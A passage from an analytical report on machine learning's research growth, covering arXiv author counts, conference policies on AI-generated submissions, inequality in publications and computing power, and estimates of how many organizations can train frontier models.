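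### How much of this is machine learning?

Li and colleagues also define "Broad AI" as papers with any of eight arXiv labels: artificial intelligence, machine learning, language, computer vision, information retrieval, multi-agent systems, neural computing and robotics. Broad AI accounted for 70.5% of the growth in computer science papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. Within Broad AI, too, the growth in papers came from growth in the number of authors, which accounted for 102.7% of it under fractional counting and 97.4% under first-author counting.

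The study counts Broad AI authors only across the whole period from 2010 to 2025, when 569,869 people, or 72% of all the computer science authors in the data, wrote 542,584 Broad AI papers. If the same share applied in 2025, about 220,000 of the 308,583 active authors would have written a Broad AI paper that year. The true share could be lower, because the 72% includes people who wrote one such paper in 2019 and have worked on databases ever since, or higher, because AI's share of papers has been rising. Assuming that at least half of the authors work on machine learning still looks cautious.

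Broad AI papers grew by about 33% a year over those thirteen years, compared with 21% for computer science as a whole. At these rates, the number of papers doubles every 2.4 years in broad AI and every 3.6 years in computer science. The percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic figures.

### Where the new authors come from

A new author on arXiv may already be a published researcher. Li and colleagues matched authors to outside publication records and found that roughly three-quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper between 2010 and 2024 had already published somewhere, the largest group of them in computer science. Of the 2024 newcomers who had never posted a paper to arXiv in any field and whom the team could trace, 44% already had a formal computer science publication.

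Part of the growth in arXiv submissions comes from researchers becoming more likely to post preprints. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers on arXiv rose 12.3-fold, while the number in DBLP only doubled. Over the same period, the share of DBLP's active authors with a linked preprint rose by 25 percentage points.

The number of machine learning researchers probably grew by between 7% and 34% a year on average, based on author counts from DBLP and arXiv. From 2010–2012 to 2021–2023, the number of computer science authors rose by about 7% a year in DBLP and about 23% a year on arXiv. The number of Broad AI authors on arXiv rose by about 34% a year up to 2023–2025. The 7% figure is probably too low for machine learning, which has almost certainly grown faster than the rest of computer science. The 34% figure is too high because it includes people who were already doing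 this research and only later began to post it on arXiv. The range is wide, but it excludes both stagnation and the growth rates that conferences now report.

In 2024, 26,104 authors who had previously published only in other fields posted computer science papers on arXiv. About 40% of them had mainly published in the life sciences and medicine, and 35% in engineering. The annual number of these arrivals grew about twentyfold between 2010 and 2024, compared with sevenfold for people who had already published in computer science. Some of these arrivals will have applied a standard method to a problem in their own discipline, and some will have changed careers, but the records do not show which.

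Authors also leave in large numbers. Of the 155,620 who were active in 2021, 56% had no computer science paper on arXiv in 2025. Some of them may still be in research, since people can publish elsewhere or come back after a gap, as the 36,574 returning authors did. Still, only 22% of authors active in 2025 had also been active in 2021, and 66% had posted their first computer science paper there after 2021. If every author active in 2021 had agreed not to publish some kind of result, more than three-quarters of those active in 2025 would not have been part of the agreement.

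Newcomers who first publish with an established researcher are more likely to keep publishing. Li and colleagues followed people who published their first computer science paper between 2010 and 2022. Of those whose first paper included an established computer scientist, 71% published again within three years, compared with 52% of those whose coauthors were all newcomers. Experienced coauthors may not be the cause, since established groups may choose students who already want a research career. The first group was ten times as large as the second, so most newcomers begin alongside someone who could pass on a norm.

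### The most prolific authors

The average can also stay stable while the gap between authors grows. The 68,081 people active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their mean fractional output by 41%, from 0.699 to 0.988. The overall average stayed flat only because so many newcomers had small shares of one or two papers.

The 2,512 most prolific authors each had more than four fractional papers in 2025, which means appearing on more than 19 papers if their teams were of average size. They made up 0.8% of active authors and produced about 17,350 papers, 11% of the total. Nine in ten of them were already active in 2021, but only 558 were above the same threshold that year.

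Some of these prolific authors may be several people who share a name. The name cleaning by Li and colleagues changes the 2025 author count by only 1.4%, which suggests that it seldom separated such people. The number of papers under a shared name would also rise each year as more people with that name joined the field. Counting them as one author would exaggerate both the 11% and the 41%, and understate the growth in the number of authors.

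Name errors are less likely to explain all of the widening gap. Li and colleagues ranked authors by their output in 2018–2020 and divided them into twenty groups of people who had started at a similar level. Inequality rose within every group. Among the top 5% by first-author papers, the mean rose by about a third between 2021 and 2025 while the median stayed at two papers a year, because a minority of already productive people had become much more productive. Among the top 5% by fractional count, 56% increased their output and 43% reduced it.

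The share of authors with less than a quarter of a paper to their credit has grown. Among people in their first year on arXiv's computer science pages, it rose from 47% in 2021 to 57% in 2025. Nine in ten of all low-output authors in 2025 had a single paper with at least five names on it. Author counts include all of them, though some may have done little more than supply data or run one experiment. The number of people able to lead a research project has probably grown more slowly than the number of authors.

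### Thin papers and AI tools

ICML's program chairs give a different account of the surge. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes rising concern about the many submissions that do not advance the field, a problem the chairs believe generative AI has made worse. They single out "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers that are small variations on one theme.

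ICML's rules for 2026 treat all of an author's submissions as prior work. Related submissions must cite and discuss each other, which makes it harder to split one idea into several papers. If the chairs find slicing, low-quality AI-generated papers or other abuse, they may reject every submission by anyone listed on the offending paper, including a group leader who knew nothing about it. Anyone who submits four or more papers must also help run the review process. Despite these penalties, ICML received twice as many submissions as the year before. Agarwal and colleagues do not estimate how many thin papers there are, so the rules are evidence that a problem exists but don't show how large it is.

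ICLR rejected 779 papers early, 4% of submissions, for violations of all kinds, including citing documents that did not exist. According to ICLR, many submissions had this error, which is typical of language models. Its chairs ran a program that extracted the references from each submission and checked them against bibliographic databases and the web. Area chairs then looked at the flagged references, and the program chairs checked them again by hand. They rejected every paper with a confirmed case. The share of AI-written papers could be higher than 4%, because anyone who checks the references can submit one without being caught. A paper with an invented reference may also still contain worthwhile research.

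NeurIPS (2026) went further in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The organizers required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They acknowledged that AI can make research more productive, but considered AI-written papers an acute risk to peer review. AI can probably generate an argument more easily than an experiment, so the risk may be greater there than in the main track.

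The writing in accepted papers also shows signs of AI use. Rangarajan and Krishnan found about 50% more words that exaggerate importance or novelty in NeurIPS abstracts in 2024 than in 2015, and the gap between machine learning and other fields widened faster after 2022. This is consistent with the spread of AI writing assistants, but it doesn't show that they led to more papers, since an author may use one to polish a paper that would have existed anyway.

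Monthly submissions to arXiv in all fields roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more papers with little in them. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a cap that *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) describes as a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

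Part of that rise came from October having one more day than September. Submissions per day rose by only about 1%, whereas they would have risen by about 3% if they had kept doubling every two years. The cap may have had a small effect, but one month is too short to distinguish that from ordinary variation.

The cap probably did not have a large effect, because most papers come from people who write only a few. It allows 24 papers a year, while the average computer science author appears on between two and three, and only one author of each paper has to submit it. Even if the cap had prevented a fifth of the output of the 2,512 most prolific authors, the number of computer science papers would have fallen by about 2%.

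Rules like these will also affect future submission counts. As Li and colleagues note, ICLR 2027 allows each author only one submission that has no eligible reviewer among its authors, and since January 2026 arXiv has required newcomers to have either a personal endorsement or both an institutional email address and earlier papers in the relevant area. If submissions slow down, the reason may be these rules rather than slower growth in the number of researchers.

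### How far both accounts can be true

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different years. The arXiv data in *Behind the Paper Explosion* end in 2025, and the ICLR data end with the 2025 conference, before submissions rose from 11,603 to 19,525. Computer science papers on arXiv increased by about 18% a year between 2021 and 2025, whereas submissions to arXiv as a whole had doubled in two years by September 2026, a rate of about 41% a year. Nobody has yet published the same breakdown for 2026, so the finding that an increase in authors explains nearly all the growth may not hold for the period when growth was fastest.

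ICML's submissions doubled in one year, while the number of active computer science authors on arXiv took four years to double, so the growth in submissions would be hard to explain by new researchers alone. Established researchers could have chosen ICML more often, for example because it stopped requiring in-person attendance for accepted papers. Resubmissions of papers rejected by other conferences, splitting research into more papers, and faster writing could also have contributed. ICML could help narrow down the causes by publishing the number of distinct authors who submitted each year.

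The table of authors puts a rough limit on how much AI tools could have inflated the number of papers up to 2025 by raising the output of existing authors. People active in both 2021 and 2025 produced about 19,700 more papers in the later year, by fractional count, which is 26% of the net increase of 74,700. AI tools are unlikely to be responsible for all of those extra papers, since people four years further into a career often have students and more collaborators. Even if they were, the number of papers would still have grown by 71% without that increase, instead of 96%.

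This limit does not apply to newcomers, and AI may have had a larger effect among them. If a language model helps a chemist write her first machine learning paper, which she could not have written without it, the paper counts in the breakdown as growth in authors, not in output per author. The same is true if a student uses AI to produce a weak paper and never publishes again. AI assistance may therefore be one reason the number of authors has grown, rather than a competing explanation for the growth in submissions.

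The growth in the number of authors has made it harder to get everyone to agree to a limit on publishing, but it is much weaker evidence that more people can produce the results the limit would be meant to stop.

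## How unequally are standing and computing power divided among researchers?

In machine learning, a minority of authors appears on a large share of the papers, and a minority of organizations owns most of the computing power. The people who publish the most are often not the people who have the most computing power. If a small group of researchers wrote most of the important papers, a limit on publishing might need only that group's agreement. Computing power could narrow the group further, because only people who have thousands of chips can run experiments that need them.

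### Measuring unequal output

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found a regular pattern, now called Lotka's law:

number of authors with n papers ≈ C / n^a

Under Lotka's law, the number of authors with n papers is C/nᵃ, where C is the number with one paper and a is a constant that varies by field. Lotka put a at about 2. At that value, for every 100 people who have written one paper, about 25 have written two, 11 have written three and one has written ten. If nobody has more than 100 papers, authors with ten or more are 6% of all authors but have 45% of the authorships (an authorship is one name on one paper). The 61% of authors with only one paper have 19%.

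*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity* (2021) applied the law to 9,734 AI papers from 2008 to 2017. The number of authors grew from 1,481 to 6,973 a year, and that growth alone changes the curve, because someone who first published in 2017 had little time to write ten papers. The curve also depends on who gets credit. Lotka counted only the senior author, but the AI papers most often had three. If every author counts, a professor who signs the work of 20 students has 20 papers. Under either rule, the law describes how often people publish and doesn't measure whether anyone uses the results.

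The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, reduces inequality to one number. It is the average difference between two people drawn at random, divided by twice the mean:

G = average of |x_i − x_j| / (2 × mean)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large group has everything. But very different groups can have the same coefficient. If nine of ten authors have one paper each and the tenth has 11, the coefficient is 0.45. It is also 0.45 if five authors have one paper each and the other five have 19 each. Withholding more than half the papers would take one person in the first group and three in the second. We therefore can't tell from the Gini coefficient how many people would have to agree to a limit.

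*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found about 15.2 million authors in Scopus, a database covering all the sciences, between 1996 and 2011. Only 150,608 of them, just under 1%, published in all 16 years. They accounted for 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations.

The 87.1% does not mean that the core did most of the work or could have stopped it, even though the core looks small enough to organize and important enough to matter. A paper counts toward the core's total even if only one of its ten authors belongs to the core. The measure would also fit machine learning badly, because most authors now posting on arXiv are too new to have a long unbroken record there. A researcher who joined a secretive company and stopped publishing would drop out of the core, perhaps just as her work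 became more important.

### Prolific authors at AI conferences

*Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) covers 87,137 papers from 11 AI conferences between 2014 and 2023. It defines a prolific author as someone who publishes at least five papers at one conference in one year. Over 250 of the more than 13,000 authors at NeurIPS 2023, or about 2%, met that definition. The author with the most papers in 2023 had over 80 across the 11 conferences.

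Azad and Banu's most striking reported result is that 1% of authors contributed to over 50% of the 2023 papers at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. NeurIPS had about four distinct authors for each main-track paper that year. If CVPR was similar, 1% of its authors would have to average more than 12 papers each to cover half the total, even if no two of them shared a paper. Yet the threshold for being prolific was five papers, and only the most extreme authors had over 20. Perhaps they rounded the 1% down, or counted a paper twice when two prolific authors had signed it. Output at CVPR is surely concentrated, but probably less so than they report.

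Concentration also depends on a conference's rules. IJCAI, a general AI conference, lets each author submit at most eight papers a year, and prolific authors contributed to less than 3% of its recent papers. Azad and Banu estimate that the cap left room for at most five acceptances per author, so almost nobody could qualify as prolific. A conference can therefore limit how much one person publishes there, but its authors may not publish less overall, since they can send their other papers elsewhere.

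When coauthors split the credit, arXiv's most prolific computer scientists account for only about a tenth of the papers, so being named on many papers doesn't mean doing a large share of the work. Very high output can even keep a researcher from being recognized. *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* (Grove, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the data company Clarivate excluded 432 authors, across all fields, from its list of highly cited researchers because they had published an extreme amount.

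### Who writes the most cited papers

Citations are a better guide to influence than the number of papers, although researchers also cite work to criticize it or out of habit. Stanford HAI identifies the 100 most cited AI publications of each year, which for 2024 is about one in every 2,600. Universities wrote more of the 2024 list than any other sector, as in earlier years. Companies working without outside partners wrote 17 of the top 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024.

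Companies also write papers with universities. Stanford University and Google led the 2024 list with seven papers each, followed by Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with five each. Google must therefore have written at least one of its seven with an outside partner. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an earlier finding that AI papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other AI papers.

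The drop from 19 to six could mean that companies have less influence on research or that they publish less of their best work. The second explanation better fits their growing secrecy about models and their growing share of notable models over the same years. The 2024 list may also change, because its papers have had little time to collect citations.

### How a model becomes "notable"

Universities are in a much weaker position when measured by notable models. Stanford HAI reports 95 for 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Companies and universities together produced five, and other kinds of organization produced two.

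Epoch AI puts a trained model on its list of notable models if it meets any one of six conditions:

- It has over 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- It has over a million monthly users.
- It achieved state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognized benchmark (a standard test).
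- It has comparable historical significance.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be at least as notable on other grounds.

Several of these conditions favor companies. If the most expensive model cost $400 million, a new one would need to cost $4 million to qualify by cost. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the median leading research university in states that take part in a federal program to build research capacity spent $6.1 million on all its computing research in a year. A million monthly users usually means a commercial product. The citation test is more open to universities, but hardly any model from 2025 could have gathered 5,000 citations by February 2026, when Stanford HAI copied the list. Epoch AI's dataset page gives a lower threshold of 1,000 citations and notes that the list is not exhaustive. A university's best chance in a model's first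 year is therefore to beat a benchmark or persuade the staff.

The sector totals also understate university work. Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models in 2025, more than Meta did, and the University of Illinois contributed to three. Most of these must have been joint projects, since only one model came from universities alone.

Still, the cost condition cannot explain the whole gap. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) used an older definition of "notable", based on citations, historical importance and performance but not cost. Of the models in the top quarter by training compute for their time, universities produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, while company-only teams produced about 81% in 2022. Selecting large models favors rich organizations, but it did so in 2010 too, when universities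 were ahead.

The 87-to-1 ratio is good evidence about who builds large and widely used models, but it provides little evidence about who comes up with new methods, because the list includes only models and so leaves out training techniques and ways to examine a model's internal workings.

### What university groups can use

Researchers do most of this work on graphics processing units, or GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about their GPUs. Typically, a researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing, and 10% had access to H100s, then the newest type of GPU. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. The survey was small, and because it spread by word of mouth and social media, people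 frustrated by a shortage may have been more likely to answer.

Two larger studies of published papers both found a median of about four GPUs or the equivalent. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024. The median accepted paper used four GPUs and had five authors. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,921 papers from three conferences on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language. In 2025, the median paper with usable hardware details reported GPUs with a combined peak of 1,248 trillion operations a second, about as much as four A100s, the generation before the H100.

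These medians include company papers, and published figures are often too low. Only about one in six of the papers Hao and colleagues examined gave the number of GPUs. They also surveyed 229 first authors. Where the answers could be compared with the papers, 46% were higher than the published figure and 15% were lower. Some published figures left out experiments that didn't make it into the final version. The mean was 46 GPUs, more than ten times the median, because a few projects used very large numbers.

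Median computing capability in the language papers grew about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mostly through newer chips and somewhat larger sets of them. Khandelwal and colleagues also timed short stretches of training on typical academic hardware and calculated how long full runs would take. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100 GPUs with better software settings could do it in 18 days. A version with 6.9 billion weights would take the same four GPUs 170 days, longer than most academics could reserve them.

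The leading companies' models are far beyond this range. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 30% of that speed, eight H100s would need more than 6,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at American universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. If these rates continued, industry's lead over universities would double about every 20 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies owned less than 40% of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Public researchers can rent time on company machines, so their share of ownership understates what they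 could use if they had the money.

Some academics have access to much more computing power than others. A Swiss initiative planned to give the country's universities 10,000 H100s, while a professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had only four consumer GPUs, in a desktop computer. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a government pilot that shares computing power, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. But researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

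*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that after 2012, when deep learning took off, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence at the main AI conferences, while other universities lost ground. The paper attributes this divergence to computing power. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), which Ahmed and Wahed wrote with Neil Thompson, argued that companies were gaining control over the technology's future. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the market was pricing academics out.

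### Does computing power bring influence?

An earlier CSET survey of more than 400 American AI researchers found less reason for concern. More of them named talent than computing power as important for their projects' success. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues), the scholarly account of the survey, found little evidence that company researchers used significantly more computing power than academics did.

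This can be true even though companies own most of the chips. Most researchers at a company do not run its largest training jobs, and academics choose questions they can study with the equipment they have. Between 70% and 80% of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey used GPUs for tasks such as refining existing models, running them or training small ones, while 17% pre-trained models with under a billion weights. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only 13% of papers were about pre-training, and researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models. Researchers who have adapted in this way may not feel short of chips, but their choice of topics still depends on what companies release.

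Chen and colleagues tested whether the papers with the most computing power were also the most influential. They multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest setup by the chips' peak speed, then ranked each year's papers by the result. From 2020 to 2023, the top 20% had 84% to 90% of all reported computing power. These papers received 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If computing power had made no difference, they would have received about 20% of each.

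Their conclusion that computing power is more concentrated than influence does not quite follow. The 27% to 32% is the share of citations going to the papers with the most GPUs, not to the most cited papers, so citations could be just as concentrated as GPUs, only in different papers. The comparison does show that the two rankings differ. About 14.5% of the high-capability papers were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others, and more than 70% of the most cited papers came from outside the high-capability group.

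The link between computing power and citations is also weak after allowing for topic, year, conference and team size. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile, and computing power explained only another 0.4% of the variation between papers. A different adjustment for field reduced the rise to 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

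This evidence covers ordinary published research. Only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs, and companies seldom describe their largest training runs at these conferences. Some papers also use a company's model over the internet, which takes no GPUs of one's own but still depends on the company's. The weak link shows that people with modest equipment can write papers that many others use, but not that a small group could build a leading model without computing power.

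Some of their methods also make large models cheaper to train, so a group that could never train a frontier model may still help others do so. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo introduced FlashAttention, a faster way to perform a central step in transformers. Khandelwal and colleagues used it to shorten their own training times.

### Several hierarchies

Universities lead on some measures and companies on others, by wide margins in both directions.

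| Measure | Universities | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 68.1% | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| Foundation model papers, by senior author, 2022–2024 | 74% | 22% | Hao and colleagues |
| 100 most cited AI publications, 2024 | More than any other sector | 6 without outside partners | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 1 of 95 alone | 87 of 95 alone | Stanford HAI |
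| Performance of AI supercomputers, by owner, 2025 | About 15%, including governments | About 80% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |

The ranking of countries also depends on the measure. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and received 20.6% of the citations, compared with 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States. The average American publication therefore received about 50% more citations than the average Chinese one, though 39% of publications had no known country. American authors contributed to 46 of the 100 most cited papers and Chinese authors to 41, with some papers counting for both. The United States was well ahead only in notable models.

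The field therefore has several hierarchies that are only loosely linked. Google is near the top of all of them. It has produced more notable models than any other organization since 2014, shares first place for highly cited papers in 2024, and along with Microsoft has published more foundation model papers than any university. OpenAI produced the largest number of notable models in 2025 but is not among the 15 organizations that Stanford HAI lists for highly cited papers. An agreement among the most cited authors could therefore leave out the company that released the most notable models in 2025. If only the owners of the largest computers agreed, most of the people whose methods the field uses would be left out.

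## How many organizations can train a frontier model?

By the middle of 2025, twelve organizations were publicly known to have trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP, and perhaps two of them had passed 10^26. Developers can also be judged by how their best model compares with the best in the world, or by whether they have enough chips, and these methods pick out different groups. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but was still trying to catch up with the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek came fairly close to the leaders but was not on the list of developers above 10^25 FLOP.

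### Counting by training compute

Epoch AI compiled that list in mid-2025. Its staff went through the releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware, and searched public leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for models that scored as well as the weakest model known to be that large. They found 33 models, all publicly disclosed, so any model that its developer kept private would be missing.

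OpenAI built eight of the 33, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai) had two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco had one each. Many of these developers are only just above the threshold, so the count drops quickly as the threshold rises.

| Minimum training compute (FLOP) | Developers | Who drops out |
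|---|---|---|
| 1×10^25 | 12 | – |
| 2×10^25 | 8 | Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia |
| 3×10^25 | 6 | ByteDance, Mistral |
| 5×10^25 | 5 | Zhipu |
| 1×10^26 | 2 | Google, Meta, OpenAI |

The bottom row is the least reliable. The list has no compute figure for eight models from OpenAI and Google, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so either company may have passed 10^26 without appearing in the row. The two developers in the row are xAI, for Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative.

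Other sources also point to two developers, but one of the names is different. *SB 53 FAQs*, a set of questions and answers about a California bill, names xAI and OpenAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also reported two models above that threshold in April 2025, before Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's entry was probably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI lists at only 6.4×10^25.

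Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5×10^26, which brings the known models above 10^26 to at least three. It was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the lack of a larger known run is probably due more to developers keeping their training compute secret than to their runs being smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

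### Estimating compute that companies do not disclose

The count is least reliable for the companies that matter most, because none of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate. All nine high-precision estimates are for other developers' models. Most of those developers had published enough to calculate the total training compute from the size of the model and its dataset.

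If a developer discloses neither its hardware nor the model's size, Epoch AI can infer training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median estimate across all the tests. Newer models score higher with the same compute, so curves fitted to old models would give estimates that are too high. To reduce this error, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

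To check the method, Epoch AI left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the line. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5×10^25. Gemini 1.5 Pro is on the list because the method estimated 1.6×10^25 FLOP from its scores, and it would come off if that estimate were too high by the average factor.

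Epoch AI relies on cruder evidence for some models. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP. Reasoning models such as o1 use extra computation when they answer, so their training compute can no longer be inferred from their scores. Video models have no standard tests, and Epoch AI included OpenAI's Sora partly because users preferred its output to that of a Meta model trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP.

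Another 22 models may be above the threshold. Errors in the estimates affect the number of models more than the number of developers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would remain on the list even if several of their entries were wrong. Aramco's place on the list depends on one low-precision estimate of 1.1×10^25.

Inferring compute from scores also blurs the difference between counting by compute and counting by capability. A company that finds a more efficient training method will look as if it had used more compute.

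### Why a fixed threshold takes in more developers

Steady growth in the size of training runs is enough to carry more developers past a fixed threshold. In a hypothetical example, the largest developer's biggest run uses 5×10^26 FLOP, and each other developer's biggest run is half the size of the next one up. Every developer's runs then grow fivefold a year, as those of frontier language models have since 2020.

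| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Developers above 10^26 | Developers above a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.5×10^27 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.25×10^28 | 7 | 4 |

In this example, two more developers pass the fixed threshold each year only because it falls further below the largest training run, and no developer catches up with another.

Crossing the 10^26 threshold also becomes cheaper. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a 10^26 run in the high tens of millions of dollars. Computing performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continued, a run costing $80 million would cost about $24 million three years later, before any savings from better training methods.

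Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would pass each threshold of training compute. It estimated the largest training run of each future year from investment, chip prices and the length of the run, then assumed that the compute used for other notable models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010. The median projection was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in a scenario where investment stalls and 528 in one where it booms.

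The same projection has very few models near the leading edge. In the median case, the number of models released each year that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute reaches only 11 in 2030. This range is also wide, from three if only one or two developers keep investing to 56 if the industry spreads across more developers.

Kumar and Manning started from the total compute likely to be available and divided it among models of different sizes. Their median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, a count that Epoch AI's projection reaches about a year earlier. They also expect the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest to stay at 14 to 16 a year.

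Both forecasts count models rather than the developers who would have to join a restraint agreement. The mid-2025 list averages 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 235 models would come from about 85 developers, and 11 models near the leading edge would come from four. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because the 235 models are a cumulative total and the same companies keep adding to it.

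Kumar and Manning's reasoning also gives an upper limit on how many developers can carry out a training run as large as the year's largest. If the largest run takes a share s of all the compute used to train released models that year, the limit is 1/s developers. GPT-3 took 46% of the recorded total in 2020, so at most two developers could have carried out a run of that size. Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022, which raised the limit to six.

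Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, but only three are known so far. It assumed that the number of notable models with compute estimates would grow by 18% a year, and so far that assumption has failed. Stanford HAI reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. Developers may also have chosen smaller training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how leading companies use much of their compute for experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long and expensive run.

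Still, three is almost certainly too low. The number of H100s needed to finish a 10^26 run in 100 days, at 30% of their maximum speed, is:

10^26 / (10^15 × 0.3 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 39,000

OpenAI had about ten times that capacity at the end of 2024. Several companies could have passed 10^26 since then without straining their resources, and none of them would have had to announce it.

### Counting by capability

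A compute threshold does not measure how well a developer uses its compute. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer notes that evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Alibaba and DeepSeek both produced notable models in 2025, though neither had a model on the 10^25 list.

An alternative is to count every developer whose best model is within some distance of the best overall. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a seven-point gap is about half a year of progress. The count depends on the gap allowed, and with no gap there is always exactly one frontier developer, barring a tie. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight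 model was six to seven months behind on the cybersecurity version of the index. Its developer, Z.ai, would narrowly miss a six-month limit for that skill and easily meet a one-year limit.

The choice of test also matters. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks, even though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights. On one of those benchmarks, the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition for American high school students, Stanford HAI's chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%. Olmo therefore made three times as many mistakes, so "comparable" seems generous. The test is also too easy to separate the leading models from one another.

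Epoch AI's assessment in May 2026 suggests there are two or three frontier developers, at most half as many as the six that had models above 3×10^25 FLOP a year earlier. It ranked OpenAI and Anthropic as the top two in agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. It placed Google DeepMind behind them but still in the race, and described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

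### Counting by computing capacity

Computing capacity shows which organizations could train a leading model, whether or not they have done so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
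| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

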